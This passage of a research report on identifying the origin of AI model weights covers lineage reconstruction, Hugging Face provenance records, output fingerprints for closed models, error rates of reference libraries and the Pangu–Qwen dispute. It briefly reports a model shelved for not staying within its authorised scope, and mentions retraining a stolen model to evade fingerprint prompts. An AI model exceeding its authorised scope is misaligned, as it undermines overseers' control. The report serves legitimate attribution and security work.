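Reordering the hidden units would break this measure, but ordinary fine-tuning does not reorder them. In a test tree of 21 models, the correlation between D and the number of steps between two models was 0.99. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, the method instead uses the rank of uₗ − vₗ, which is the number of independent directions in which the two layers differ. LoRA changes each layer in only a few directions, so this rank is low for close relatives.

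Distance is the same in both directions and can't show which model is the parent. For that the method uses kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation in a set of numbers comes from extreme values:

k(u) = Σₗ E[(uₗ − μₗ)⁴] / (E[(uₗ − μₗ)²])²

where μₗ is the average weight in layer l. The eight weights −1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1 have a kurtosis of 1. The weights −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 have the same standard deviation but a kurtosis of 4. In the experiments, kurtosis rose almost steadily during pretraining and fell almost steadily during fine-tuning. If one of two models is a fine-tuned version of the other, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the parent.

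The two measurements combine into a cost for making model i the parent of model j:

M(i, j) = D(i, j) + λ·[k(i) < k(j)]

The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is 30% of the average distance. This penalizes a parent with lower kurtosis than its child, but a small enough distance can outweigh the penalty. The inequality is reversed for pretraining. A standard algorithm then finds the tree with the lowest total of distances and penalties. The algorithm would also link unrelated models into a tree, so the method sorts the collection into clusters of nearby models before running it.

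Horwitz and colleagues tested this on four sets of 105 image-recognition models, with five trees in each set. They counted a link as correct only if it joined the right pair of models in the right direction. Accuracy was 100% for LoRA models with varying ranks, 96% for LoRA models with the same rank and 94% for full fine-tuning. For a set that mixed LoRA with full fine-tuning, the paper gives both 83% and 90%. On Stable Diffusion, the method got every link right except one, which wrongly made version 1.4 a child of version 1.3. In a separate test, pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 89% to 85%.

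They also ran a preliminary test on merges, which the tree-building method can't represent because it allows only one parent per model. They took three base models, averaged the weights of each pair, and fine-tuned the results. By comparing these models with known descendants of each base, they identified both parents every time. Three base models are too few to show that this would work on the complicated merges people publish.

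The main tests were easier than a real investigation. The models had about 86 million parameters, roughly 80 times fewer than Llama-2-7B. The method also received as input the number of trees in each collection and whether each model came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

### The Model Atlas

The Atlas paper applies the idea to models that people have uploaded. Its Model Atlas is a graph in which each point is a model and each arrow is a change to the weights, such as fine-tuning, quantisation or merging. A model can have several parents. The points and arrows can also carry information such as training data, licence and test scores. The paper builds a first version from declared links, covering about 63,000 models, and proposes filling in the rest from the weights.

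MoTHer did badly on real uploads. Horwitz and colleagues took three families whose lineage they already knew from declared links, and compared MoTHer with a new method that adds rules based on how people use the site:

| Family | MoTHer | Atlas method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.8% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.3% | 80.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 50.5% | 85.1% |

One rule assumes that exact duplicates and quantised copies have no children. In the documented links, 99.41% of quantised models had none, because people prefer to build on the full-precision version. A quantised copy is so close to its original that, without this rule, the method can't tell which of them is the parent of a third model. Dropping the rule for quantised copies cut accuracy on the Llama family from 80.4% to 36.6%. Other rules distinguish a series of checkpoints from a set of sibling models and use the declared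 parents of merged models where they exist. The rule for exact duplicates lowered accuracy on Stable Diffusion 2, which rose from 85.1% to 88.8% without it.

The Atlas method also uses upload dates. In 99.73% of the documented links, the parent appeared on the site before the child, so the method assumes that older uploads are higher in the tree. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary models but risky for stolen ones. If a company sells a model privately, a customer publishes a fine-tuned version, and a thief later uploads the original, the method would wrongly place the original below the fine-tuned version. An investigator with an anonymous file should ignore its upload date and rely on evidence from the weights.

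### How many models have a declared parent?

Published figures for how much of the tree is on record vary widely. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker, 2025) covers 760,460 models and notes that little is known about the relationships that produce them. The other studies count different models and have different standards for what counts as naming a source.

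The 2024 heritage paper covered over 800,000 models, at least 36% of which had no model card. Horwitz and colleagues used the language model Llama 3 to read the remaining cards, and about 35% of those contained nothing useful about the starting model. In total, about 60% of models had no usable record. Many of the other cards named only the root and skipped the models in between. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the immediate parent, which would be at most about 20% of all models.

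In 2025, when Hugging Face had more than 1.5 million models, the Atlas paper reported that under 30% of models had a named parent. An undated count by librarian-bots' *Base model explorer*, a tool hosted on the site, found base-model information for 336,632 of 886,925 models, or 38%. Different dates or selections of models could explain the small gap.

In June 2026, Ajibode and colleagues reported finding a starting model for 93.46% of the 317,133 language models they studied. This figure depends on which models they included and where they looked. They began with a January 2025 list of 1,048,575 models and removed more than two thirds of them, including every model missing either a task label or an accessible configuration file. They then looked for a starting model in both the configuration file and the base_model entry. The configuration file often lists one even when the uploader left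 base_model blank. For example, the file for a chatbot called rockchatbot lists Microsoft's DialoGPT-small.

But they counted any text entered where the starting model should be named. One model's entry was /tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x, a temporary folder on somebody's computer. The researchers knew this and treated the 93.46% as raw candidates. They then kept only parents that were public and in their own set, which left the 150,951 pairs mentioned earlier. A merged model can appear in several pairs, so these cover at most 48% of the 317,133 models. Even for those models, the check shows only that the named parent exists.

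| Study | Models counted | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and colleagues, 2024 | Over 800,000 | Card has useful information about the starting model | About 40% |
| Horwitz and colleagues, 2024 | Over 800,000 | Card names the immediate parent | At most about 20% (estimate) |
| Horwitz and colleagues, 2025 | Over 1.5 million | Uploader specifies a parent | Under 30% |
| librarian-bots, undated | 886,925 | Any base-model information | 38% |
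| Ajibode and colleagues, 2026 | 317,133 language models | Any text in the relevant fields | 93% |
| Ajibode and colleagues, 2026 | 317,133 language models | Named parent is public and in the set | At most 48% |

The original list in the 2026 study may also be incomplete. An Excel sheet holds at most 1,048,575 rows below a header, so Excel could have cut the list short.

These percentages are getting old. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman collected records of 2,942,466 public models for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (July 2026). By their yearly counts, about 60% of these models date from 2025 or 2026, after the January 2025 list. Their analysis covers the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and measures other kinds of documentation rather than declared parents. Of those models, 73% had licence information and 39% named a dataset, but only 211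 had a meaningful description in the record that the researchers' software generated. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for declared parents across the current collection.

Ajibode and colleagues also trained a program to fill in some missing records, such as the licence or the kind of modification, using a model's tags and the names of settings in its configuration file. They call this "semantic fingerprinting", but it doesn't examine the weights. It may help tidy up records when uploaders are honest, but anyone who can edit a configuration file can make it give wrong answers.

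### Missing links and missing roots

The low percentages matter less for attribution than they might seem to. Suppose someone fine-tunes Llama, someone else fine-tunes the result, and neither records what they did. An investigator with the second model can still compare it directly with Llama and find a match. A record linking the two fine-tuned models would help show who made the later changes, and the first fine-tuned model might give a clearer match than Llama if the changes were drastic.

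Weight analysis can recover a missing link between two models when the weights of both are available, but it can't identify a root whose weights are missing. The tree has no weights for closed frontier models, so there is nothing to compare an unknown descendant of one with. If two descendants of the same closed model appeared, an investigator could show that they were related, but would learn only that they shared an unidentified ancestor. Horwitz and colleagues list systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini as an open problem for the Atlas because most of the methods need weights.

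Horwitz and colleagues doubt that stricter documentation rules would complete the Atlas. They compare such rules to advice that programmers document their code, which everyone endorses but few follow, and point out that new rules would do nothing for the millions of models already online. Their argument is persuasive for hobbyists' fine-tunes but much less so for roots, since far fewer organisations train large models from scratch and a government could deal with them individually. The 63,000 models in the first Atlas formed only 28 connected groups, which suggests that a very large number of models may descend from very few roots. The number of groups is not an exact count of roots, because a merge can join two families into one group.

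The model tree can include a base model but miss a model built on it. In March 2026, an identifier in API traffic (the messages that software exchanges with a model's servers) revealed that the code editor company Cursor had built its model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor sold access to Composer 2 without publishing its weights, so there was no file to compare and no declared parent to look up.

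If the weights of Composer 2 leaked, an investigator could probably match them to Kimi K2.5. As with miqu-1-70b and Llama-2-70B, the match would point to the developer of the base model. To identify Cursor, the investigator would need a library that included a sample of Composer 2 itself, which only Cursor or someone with access to its files could provide.

Models can also be missing from the tree because they were deleted. Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 source models and found that 1,612 of them, about 5%, were missing for this reason. They could restore Stable Diffusion 1.5's place in the graph because thousands of other models still referred to it by name. Recovering a deleted model's weights is harder but sometimes possible. The 2024 heritage paper cites earlier work that reconstructed a base model's weights from a small number of its LoRA descendants. It would be far simpler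 for a library to save a copy, or at least a fingerprint, before the model is deleted.

Other models are publicly listed but "gated", which means that a user must accept the owner's conditions or ask for approval before downloading the files. A library without access can still list a gated model as a possible source, but it has no weights to compare. Even with access, a library would need to check whether the conditions restrict keeping or sharing the weights before storing a permanent copy.

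A private company owns the site and decides what it hosts and how outsiders can download it. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia confirmed that it was buying that company and promised to leave the site open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*. Nvidia may well keep that promise, but it also develops AI models, so the main public source of reference samples would belong to one of the developers whose models a library needs to cover. A library that kept its own copies could keep working if Nvidia later changed the rules, but it would still depend on the site for new models.

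## What reference material exists for closed and secret models?

Some reference material exists for closed models, because customers can record a model's answers and an investigator can later compare them with those of a model run from a leaked file. How useful this material is depends on what the interface returns and whether anyone saved it.

### Recording a model's answers

A single answer makes a poor reference because a model's wording is partly random. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens, and the top-p setting excludes the least probable ones. A useful record therefore contains several answers to each prompt, with the date, the exact model name and the settings.

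Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTDNA*, designed a fingerprint for this kind of record. They found that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's answers about as much as switching to another model in the same family. DistDNA therefore records each known model eight times at different settings. Each recording has four answers to each of 20 prompts, for a total of 640 answers per model.

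A separate program turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for answers of similar meaning. The similarity of two answers a and b is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical lists and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. For one prompt, the distance between model A and model B is then

d² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 · mean k(a, b)

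The first two averages compare each model's answers with its own other answers, and the third compares A's answers with B's. If the two models answer alike, the three averages are about equal and d² is near zero. DistDNA averages d² over the 20 prompts and picks the known model whose recording gives the lowest average.

Hu and colleagues tested this on 115 open-weight models, most of them small. DistDNA identified the right model 81.29% of the time from 80 answers generated at unknown settings. The best earlier method was right 73.66% of the time, and guessing would be right 0.87% of the time. Training a classifier on the recordings raised DistDNA's accuracy to 89.93%.

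DistDNA also recorded 86 commercial services and picked the right one in 448 of 516 tests. Of the 68 errors, 63 confused two models of the same family, such as two versions of GLM, so it got the family right 99% of the time. That works well for attribution because the family usually identifies the developer. But the services came from only six families and included no OpenAI or Anthropic models.

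In these tests the collection always included the right answer, but Hu and colleagues ran a separate test with some models left out. A distance threshold chosen to accept 95% of the recorded models also accepted 83.5% of the missing ones, wrongly matching them to something in the collection. A trained filter reduced this to 52%. A stricter version reduced it to 18%, but rejected 15.5% of the recorded models. DistDNA is thus much better at choosing among recorded models than at recognising that the source is missing.

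### Comparing lists of likely tokens

Some interfaces return the most probable next tokens as well as the text. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, use such lists as a fingerprint. They give each model 250 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and take its 20 most probable next tokens. If F_a(p) is model a's list for prompt p, the similarity of models a and b is the average over all prompts of

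|F_a(p) ∩ F_b(p)| / |F_a(p) ∪ F_b(p)|

Two lists of 20 that have 10 tokens in common contain 30 different tokens between them, so they score 10/30, or about 0.33. On 32 open-weight models, the average scores were:

| Relationship between the two models | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.39 |
| Same series, different size | 0.38 |
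| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 |

The first two averages come from only three pairs each, but they show that models trained on the same data can resemble each other more than a model resembles its own base. GPT-2 and OPT, which OpenAI and Meta trained independently on overlapping web text, score 0.40. Wu and colleagues point out that no purely behavioural score can distinguish shared weights from shared data if both can produce the same behaviour. A high score is therefore a reason to compare weights, if any are available, but not proof of descent.

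TokenPrint is better at producing a shortlist. For five models that DeepSeek had built on other companies' base models, it ranked the true base first once and second four times among 33 candidates. It also tolerates some loss of precision. Storing a model's weights in 8 bits each left a similarity of 0.92 with the original, and 4 bits left 0.82 to 0.85. The 4-bit result is more relevant to the numbat file, which averages about 4.4 bits per weight, judging by its stated size. Those 4-bit scores are only just above 0.81, the highest score between two different models in the study.

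The scores above come from a layer near the end of the network, which an outsider can't observe through an interface. But the final token lists distinguish related from unrelated models slightly better, with an AUC of 0.90 compared with 0.86 for that layer. Using only the top five tokens gives an AUC of 0.87.

DeepSeek's interface gave no token probabilities for DeepSeek-V3, so Wu and colleagues asked each question 24 times and recorded the first token of every answer. They then checked how often the most common token matched the first choice of each of 13 models they could run themselves. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 86% of prompts, slightly more than any of the models that DeepSeek had trained on its own model's answers. These token counts, which are cruder than probabilities, could not reliably separate DeepSeek's relatives from other Chinese companies' models.

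The same experiment suggests that someone could fake a leak of Claude by training another model on Claude's answers to make it resemble recordings of Claude. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 69% of prompts. A version that DeepSeek had trained on its own model's answers agreed on 79%, although it contains none of DeepSeek-V3's weights.

### Signatures in the output probabilities

Token probabilities can provide evidence that is much harder to fake. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list h of d numbers by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

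ℓ = Wh

The result ℓ contains a score for every token, and the model turns these scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than d. Olmo 3 8B, an open-weight model, has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens and a d of 4,096. A given model therefore can't produce most combinations of scores, whatever the prompt, and different models can produce different combinations.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses the fact that nearly all models rescale their internal numbers to a fixed length just before the final layer. The rescaled lists lie on a sphere, which the final layer stretches and rotates into an ellipse with d dimensions. To test a leaked file, an investigator can take one recorded output, reverse the effect of the file's final layer on it, and check whether the result has length 1. In a test with four open-weight models,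 the true source was always closest by several orders of magnitude. The method even distinguished a finished model from its second-to-last checkpoint.

A forger without the weights would have to reconstruct the ellipse from the model's outputs. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this would cost over $150,000 in queries for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and would take thousands of years of computing for a typical model with 70 billion parameters.

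The investigator's record must include the probability of every token in the vocabulary. In October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider whose customers could get these probabilities, and only for a few models and through workarounds.

A later method needs only the order of the tokens. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, call a ranking r feasible for a model if some h exists for which

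argsort(Wh) = r

where argsort lists the tokens from highest score to lowest. Seven tokens have 5,040 possible orders, but a random matrix with d = 3 can produce only 352 of them. The feasible share becomes vanishingly small at the size of a real model.

They propose using this to check a supposed leak of a private model. The investigator records a few rankings from the developer's interface and uses a standard optimisation method to test whether the leaked W could produce them. If W fails the test, it is not the final layer of the model on sale. A leaked W that passes almost certainly came from someone with access to the real layer. The researchers prove that finding a matrix to fit a given set of rankings is extremely hard in the worst case, but nobody has shown that typical cases are equally hard.

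The rankings have to be long. Distinguishing Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-tuned version took the top 2,481 tokens. If an interface doesn't return that many but lets customers ban chosen tokens, an investigator can ban the top token, ask again and repeat, which would take about 2,481 requests for one ranking.

Both methods examine only the final layer, so an investigator doesn't have to run the rest of the model. This would help greatly with a 7.72-terabyte file. But a match authenticates only that layer.

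These signatures are also very fragile. Finlayson and colleagues tested 100 full rankings, and none was still feasible after one training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. Lowering the precision of the weights had the same effect. A genuine leak would therefore fail the test if someone had fine-tuned or quantised its final layer, but it should still pass if they had modified only other layers, because the test uses only W. A mismatch can rule out that the file is an exact copy of the model on sale, but not that it descends from that model.

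### What weakens the records

Developers often put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, in front of whatever the customer types, so a leaked model run without them may answer differently. In the DistDNA experiments on commercial services, the recordings and the test answers came through matching interfaces. Wu and colleagues had to reformat the prompts for all 13 of their own models to make the comparison with DeepSeek-V3 fair. Neither study compared a commercial service with a private copy of the same weights, as an investigator with a leaked file would need to do. Researchers could make that comparison now with an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, by recording answers from Moonshot's own service and from the downloaded weights.

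Safety filters create a similar mismatch. A filter that runs separately from the model can block an answer or replace it with a refusal, but the leaked file doesn't include the filter, so running it would produce the unfiltered answer. Prompts on harmless subjects should avoid most of this problem.

Developers can also replace a model without changing its name. DistDNA's list of services includes both deepseek-v4-flash and deepseek-v4-flash-0731, and a record made under the undated name is hard to interpret without its date. Resellers may advertise one model and serve another, so the recordings should come from the developer's own service where possible.

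Some customers get versions that the public can't use. For example, recordings of Anthropic's public models would not have covered Claude Mythos while only selected customers were testing it.

Finally, developers retire models. A retired model's weights can still leak, but nobody outside the company can collect new answers from it for comparison, so an investigator who starts recording answers only when a leaked file appears may be too late.

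For these reasons, someone has to archive each model's outputs while it is still being sold. Nobody knows in advance which model will leak, so the archive should cover all the important ones. The recordings should also be repeated regularly to catch silent updates. This would be cheap, since DistDNA's 640 answers come to at most about 82,000 tokens per model if each answer stops at 128 tokens, the limit in one of its tests on commercial services.

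The archive should also contain more than today's methods need, because a library of answers, unlike a library of weights, is limited to the questions somebody asked. Token rankings, even partial ones, are worth saving wherever an interface provides them.

Publishing the prompts would be a mistake because a thief who knew them could train the stolen model to respond differently. Hu and colleagues suggest keeping sets of prompts private and changing them from time to time. Retired models can't be tested on new prompts, so the old prompts would still be needed for them.

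### Models that outsiders cannot query

No archive of this kind can cover a model that outsiders have never been able to use. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Outsiders know the model's name and developer, so a library could list it as missing, but the public has had no chance to record its answers.

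If its weights leaked, the nearest available reference would probably be recordings of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. Their usefulness would depend on how OpenAI made the newer model. In the TokenPrint study, Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.81, while models from successive Qwen generations averaged only 0.37. A score near 0.8 would be strong evidence of a close relationship, but one near 0.4 would be hard to interpret because models from different companies can reach it too.

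A secret state programme is the hardest case, because outsiders may not know its models exist. If it fine-tuned an open-weight model, a public library could at least identify the base model. If it trained its own model from scratch, there might be no reference material. Text that the programme published, such as propaganda, would be a poor substitute because investigators would not know the prompts or settings that produced it. Only someone with access to the programme's files could supply a proper sample.

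### Linking unknown files to one another

Investigators can still compare unknown files with each other. Similarly, when DNA from two crime scenes matches but the person is not in their database, police know to investigate the two crimes together.

The weight comparisons described earlier work on any two files, even if nobody knows who made them. So does the refusal-based fingerprint in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, which an investigator can measure in a file but not through a commercial interface. The study compared six descendants of Llama-3.1-8B directly with one another. The quantised, adapted, fine-tuned and merged versions had similarities of 0.69 to 0.95, while a heavily pruned version scored only about 0.3 with the others. Independently trained models averaged close to zero. An investigator who had never seen Llama could therefore have concluded that most of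 these files were related.

Two linked files don't always have the same maker. Two strangers can both fine-tune Qwen, so investigators should first check whether a public base model explains the similarity. If none does, the files probably descend from a training run whose weights are not public. Even then, different people may have stolen the two files, or the developer may have given copies to several partners. The link also applies only to that run, not to other models that the same programme trained from scratch.

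Links between anonymous files become more valuable if investigators later identify one of the files. Suppose three anonymous files match one another but no known model. If investigators then learn from a defector or a seized computer who trained the model behind one of them, that evidence also applies to the other two. A reference library should keep unattributed files, or at least their fingerprints, and compare each new file with them as well as with models of known origin.

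## What does a match or a non-match show when the library is incomplete?

A search for the nearest entry always returns one, even when the library contains no relative of the model being tested. Wu and colleagues ranked 33 candidates by their similarity to R1-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on answers from its own model. Two versions of Llama-3.1-8B came first, with similarities of 0.32 and 0.29. If the list had contained none of Meta's models, the top candidate would have been R1-Qwen-14B at 0.24, which DeepSeek built on an Alibaba base model. That score is hardly more than the 0.23 typical of unrelated models in the study, but a program that reports only the ranking would still list R1-Qwen-14B first.

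The nearest entry can be wrong even when the library contains the source. For R1-Qwen-1.5B, the top candidate was Qwen3-0.6B at 0.27, and the true base, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, came second at 0.26.

An identification system with an incomplete library needs to be able to return "none of these", but some evaluations never test this. For example, the benchmark in *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) has 22 suspect models and 19 candidate parents, and the true parent is always among the candidates.

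*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares a model with 37 base models but does not always name one as the source. Its eight possible verdicts include one for no match and one for insufficient evidence. It reports a match only if the estimated probability is at least 0.90, and labels anything from 0.50 to 0.90 suggestive but not conclusive. It reports a tie if two candidates from the same family are within 0.03 of each other, which can happen when a fine-tuned model resembles two successive versions of Mistral-7B.

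### How often is a match right?

The following example is illustrative, and its error rates don't come from any real system. Suppose a library has N = 200 entries, and the chance of a false match in one comparison with an unrelated model is f = 0.1%. For a file whose source is not in the library, the chance of at least one false match is

F = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ = 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Suppose also that the test detects the true source s = 99% of the time if the library contains it. Let π be the probability, before the comparison, that it does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a match is right is

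πs / (πs + (1 − π)F)

With π = 50%, this is 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.091), or about 85%. With π = 10%, it is only about 38%. In the second case, out of 1,000 unknown files, the library contains the source of 100 and correctly matches 99 of them. About 163 of the other 900 match something by accident, so false matches outnumber true ones.

The calculation assumes that every comparison has the same error rate and that errors are independent. In a real library, a file that falsely matches one Qwen model will probably match related Qwen models too. This clustering lowers the chance of at least one false match, but an investigator who gets several at once may mistakenly think they confirm each other. The calculation also ignores the possibility that a file matches both its true source and an unrelated entry, and the very small chance that the test misses the source but matches another entry.

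Adding entries makes the library more likely to contain the source, but it also makes a false match more likely. With 2,000 entries and the same f, F rises to 86%. Lowering f helps much more. If f were 1 in 100,000, a match in the 200-entry library would be right about 98% of the time, even with π = 10%.

A match can be weak evidence that the source model is in the library. The distance threshold that Hu and colleagues tried for DistDNA accepted 95% of the models in the collection, but also 83.5% of those missing from it. If the source had a 50% chance of being in the collection, a match would raise that to only 53%.

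### Very strong matches

A score far above the threshold is much stronger evidence than one just above it, so recording only whether each model matched loses information. P-values like those of Zhu and colleagues express this difference. An investigator who makes 200 comparisons and wants at most a 5% chance of any false match can require p < 0.05/200 = 0.00025 in each.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, present a method for which this correction costs almost nothing. It finds the rotation U that best turns one model's embedding table into the other's, and then the reordering P that best agrees with U. For embeddings with d coordinates, the p-value is

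p = d! · exp(−[tr(PUᵀ)]² / 2)

The trace, tr(PUᵀ), adds up the agreement over all coordinates, and the factor d! corrects for searching every possible order. With d = 4,096, an exact copy has a trace of 4,096. The trace needed for p < 0.05 is about 244.87, or about 244.90 under the stricter limit for 200 comparisons. In both cases, the average agreement per coordinate needs to be only about 6% of perfect.

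The formula is valid only if independently trained models are randomly oriented relative to each other. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that Adam, a common training algorithm, doesn't fully satisfy the condition behind their argument, though they report excellent results in practice. An extremely small p-value makes coincidence an implausible explanation, but researchers still need to test the method on models they know are unrelated.

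### What a non-match shows

A model is declared if its developer has told the library's maintainers that it exists, and undeclared otherwise. A non-match might be evidence that a file comes from an undeclared model. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often undeclared models fail to match than declared ones do.

Suppose that the library covers every declared model and that an undeclared model has no relative in it. Leaving false matches aside, an undeclared model never matches, while a declared one goes undetected 1% of the time. The ratio is

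1 / 0.01 = 100

Now suppose that the library covers only 60% of declared models. The missing 40% never match, and the test overlooks 1% of the rest. A declared model therefore fails to match with probability

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.406

and the ratio falls to 1/0.406, or about 2.5. False matches would reduce both probabilities by almost the same factor, so they barely affect the ratio. In general, with coverage c and detection rate s, it is

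1 / (1 − cs)

| Coverage of declared models | Ratio with 99% detection | Ratio with 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 95% | 17 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 100 | 10 |

If an investigator initially gave a file a 10% chance of coming from an undeclared model, a non-match would raise this to about 92% with complete coverage but only 22% with 60% coverage. Incomplete coverage is therefore a serious problem for any agreement that would treat a non-match as a sign of a hidden model, a use that a later section discusses.

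A library's coverage should be measured by weighting each model by its chance of being the source of an unknown file, though nobody can measure that chance precisely. If there are 100 models and a library holds 95 obscure ones but lacks the five that thieves most want, it covers 95% of the models but perhaps very few of the likely sources.

Even the ratio of 100 would not apply to every undeclared model, because a non-match can reveal a secret model only if that model has no relative in the library. If a secret programme fine-tuned Qwen, for example, its model should match Qwen.

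The right threshold also depends on what the investigator wants to infer. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst failure, so they accept more missed relatives to get fewer false matches. That makes sense for public accusations of copying, but if the stricter threshold lowers the detection rate from 99% to 90%, the best possible ratio for a non-match falls from 100 to 10. An investigator who wants to infer something from a non-match should therefore report it separately, with a detection rate measured at a threshold chosen for that purpose.

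### How well do researchers know the error rates?

Nobody has shown that a real system achieves the 0.1% false-match rate in the example. For AWM, Zeng and colleagues found no false match in 90 unrelated pairs. If the true rate is f and the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − f)⁹⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of f for which this chance is 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/90) ≈ 3.3%

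The count alone can't rule out a false-match rate of about 3%. At 3.3%, almost every unrelated file would falsely match at least one entry in a library of 200. To lower the upper limit on the rate to 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 independent pairs without an error.

The 90 pairs are not independent, because Zeng and colleagues formed them from only 20 models and used each model in nine pairs. One unusual model could therefore affect nine results. At most ten of the pairs could share no models with each other, and zero errors in ten pairs gives an upper limit of 26% on the error rate.

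AWM's actual false-match rate is probably far below either limit. Unrelated pairs scored far below most true descendants, so a false match would require a very unusual pair. But this extrapolates from 20 models of moderate size, and it may not hold for models that resemble each other in ways those 20 did not.

AWM linked all 60 related pairs, but by the same calculation this shows only that its detection rate is at least 95%. With complete coverage, a 95% rate would give a non-match ratio of 20 instead of 100.

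### Calibrating on similar but unrelated models

The unrelated models in a calibration set should have similar architectures and training data, because developers often copy each other's designs and train on much the same public text. If the calibration set contains only very different models, a fingerprint that only detects a popular design will appear to work.

The cleanest test is to train several models that differ only in their random seeds. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which the fingerprint distinguished four small image generators with the same architecture, training images, algorithm and schedule. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports a similar comparison of Qwen-style language models with four different seeds. All the p-values between models were above 0.01, the threshold below which two models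 count as a match.

Because repeatedly training the largest models would be far too expensive, researchers can train many small ones, check how the scores of unrelated pairs change with size, and look for natural controls among existing large models. For example, OpenLLaMA copies the dimensions of Meta's Llama but was trained separately.

A calibration set should also include relatives that are not the right answer. *Beyond QA Matching* includes the suspect's siblings, ancestors and descendants among its 411 pairs. A test for the immediate parent needs these difficult cases, but a match with one of them shouldn't count as false when the investigator only asks whether two models share weights. The paper also checks the documented parents against public evidence, and rates that evidence as strongest for 15 of the 22 links.

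Some methods need an unrelated model to build the fingerprint itself. *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* (2025) describes a search for text that affects related models in the same way. Without an unrelated model as a control, the search sometimes found text that affected models in general, which could produce false matches.

Researchers should choose the threshold on one group of models and measure the error rates on another, keeping each developer's models in only one group. They should also report how many separate training runs they used. Seventy-eight unrelated models give 3,003 pairs, but the evidence is much closer to 78 independent experiments than to 3,003.

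### The Pangu dispute

On 4 July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted an analysis in which Yoon and colleagues claimed that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They reported an average correlation of 0.927 on the parameter-distribution fingerprint before calibrating the score properly. The four correlations in that average ranged from 0.867 for the query matrices to 0.973 for the output matrices.

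To put the score in context, they compared it with the scores of other pairs and showed that the fingerprint detects a documented case of upcycling, in which Alibaba turned Qwen-1.8B into a mixture-of-experts model. But nine of the 14 models they list for their experiments are Alibaba's, so they had few independent pairs to show how high an accidental correlation could be.

Huawei replied the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) quotes Huawei's laboratory as saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen* (zhangxinyuezhangxinyue, 2025) reports that the accusers had also pointed to a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Pangu's code. Huawei answered that it followed open-source licences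 and marked copyright in its code. The notice is weak evidence about the weights, because a developer can reuse Qwen's code and still train a model from randomly initialised weights.

The GitHub page with the analysis soon disappeared, but The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that an archived copy survived. Bin Adil and Aamir write that the dispute continued with no neutral party able to repeat the analysis.

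In the later experiments by Chen and colleagues, five of 27 independent pairs scored above 0.927, which gives an estimated false-match rate of about 19% at that threshold. Even if every true descendant scored that high, a score that high would multiply the odds that Pangu derives from Qwen by only about five. Someone who had thought the accusation 10% likely should raise that to about 38% on this evidence alone. With so few pairs, the actual false-match rate could be anywhere from 6% to 38%, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 3 to 16.

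In a benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein used, the same fingerprint found 99.2% of related pairs at a false-match rate of 1%. The two results can both be right because ordinary fine-tuning leaves the correlation close to 1. A very high threshold may therefore work well for ordinary descendants and still leave a score of 0.927 in doubt.

A better test would be to run AWM or Zhang and Goldstein's method on Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, and on similar models known to be unrelated. Huawei released Pangu's weights, so this would not require its cooperation. Both methods can compare models with different vocabularies, and AWM has already linked other upcycled models to their ancestors. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the claim remains plausible but unproven. Huawei could also offer checkpoints from early in training, a kind of evidence discussed in the next section.

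### What a true match means

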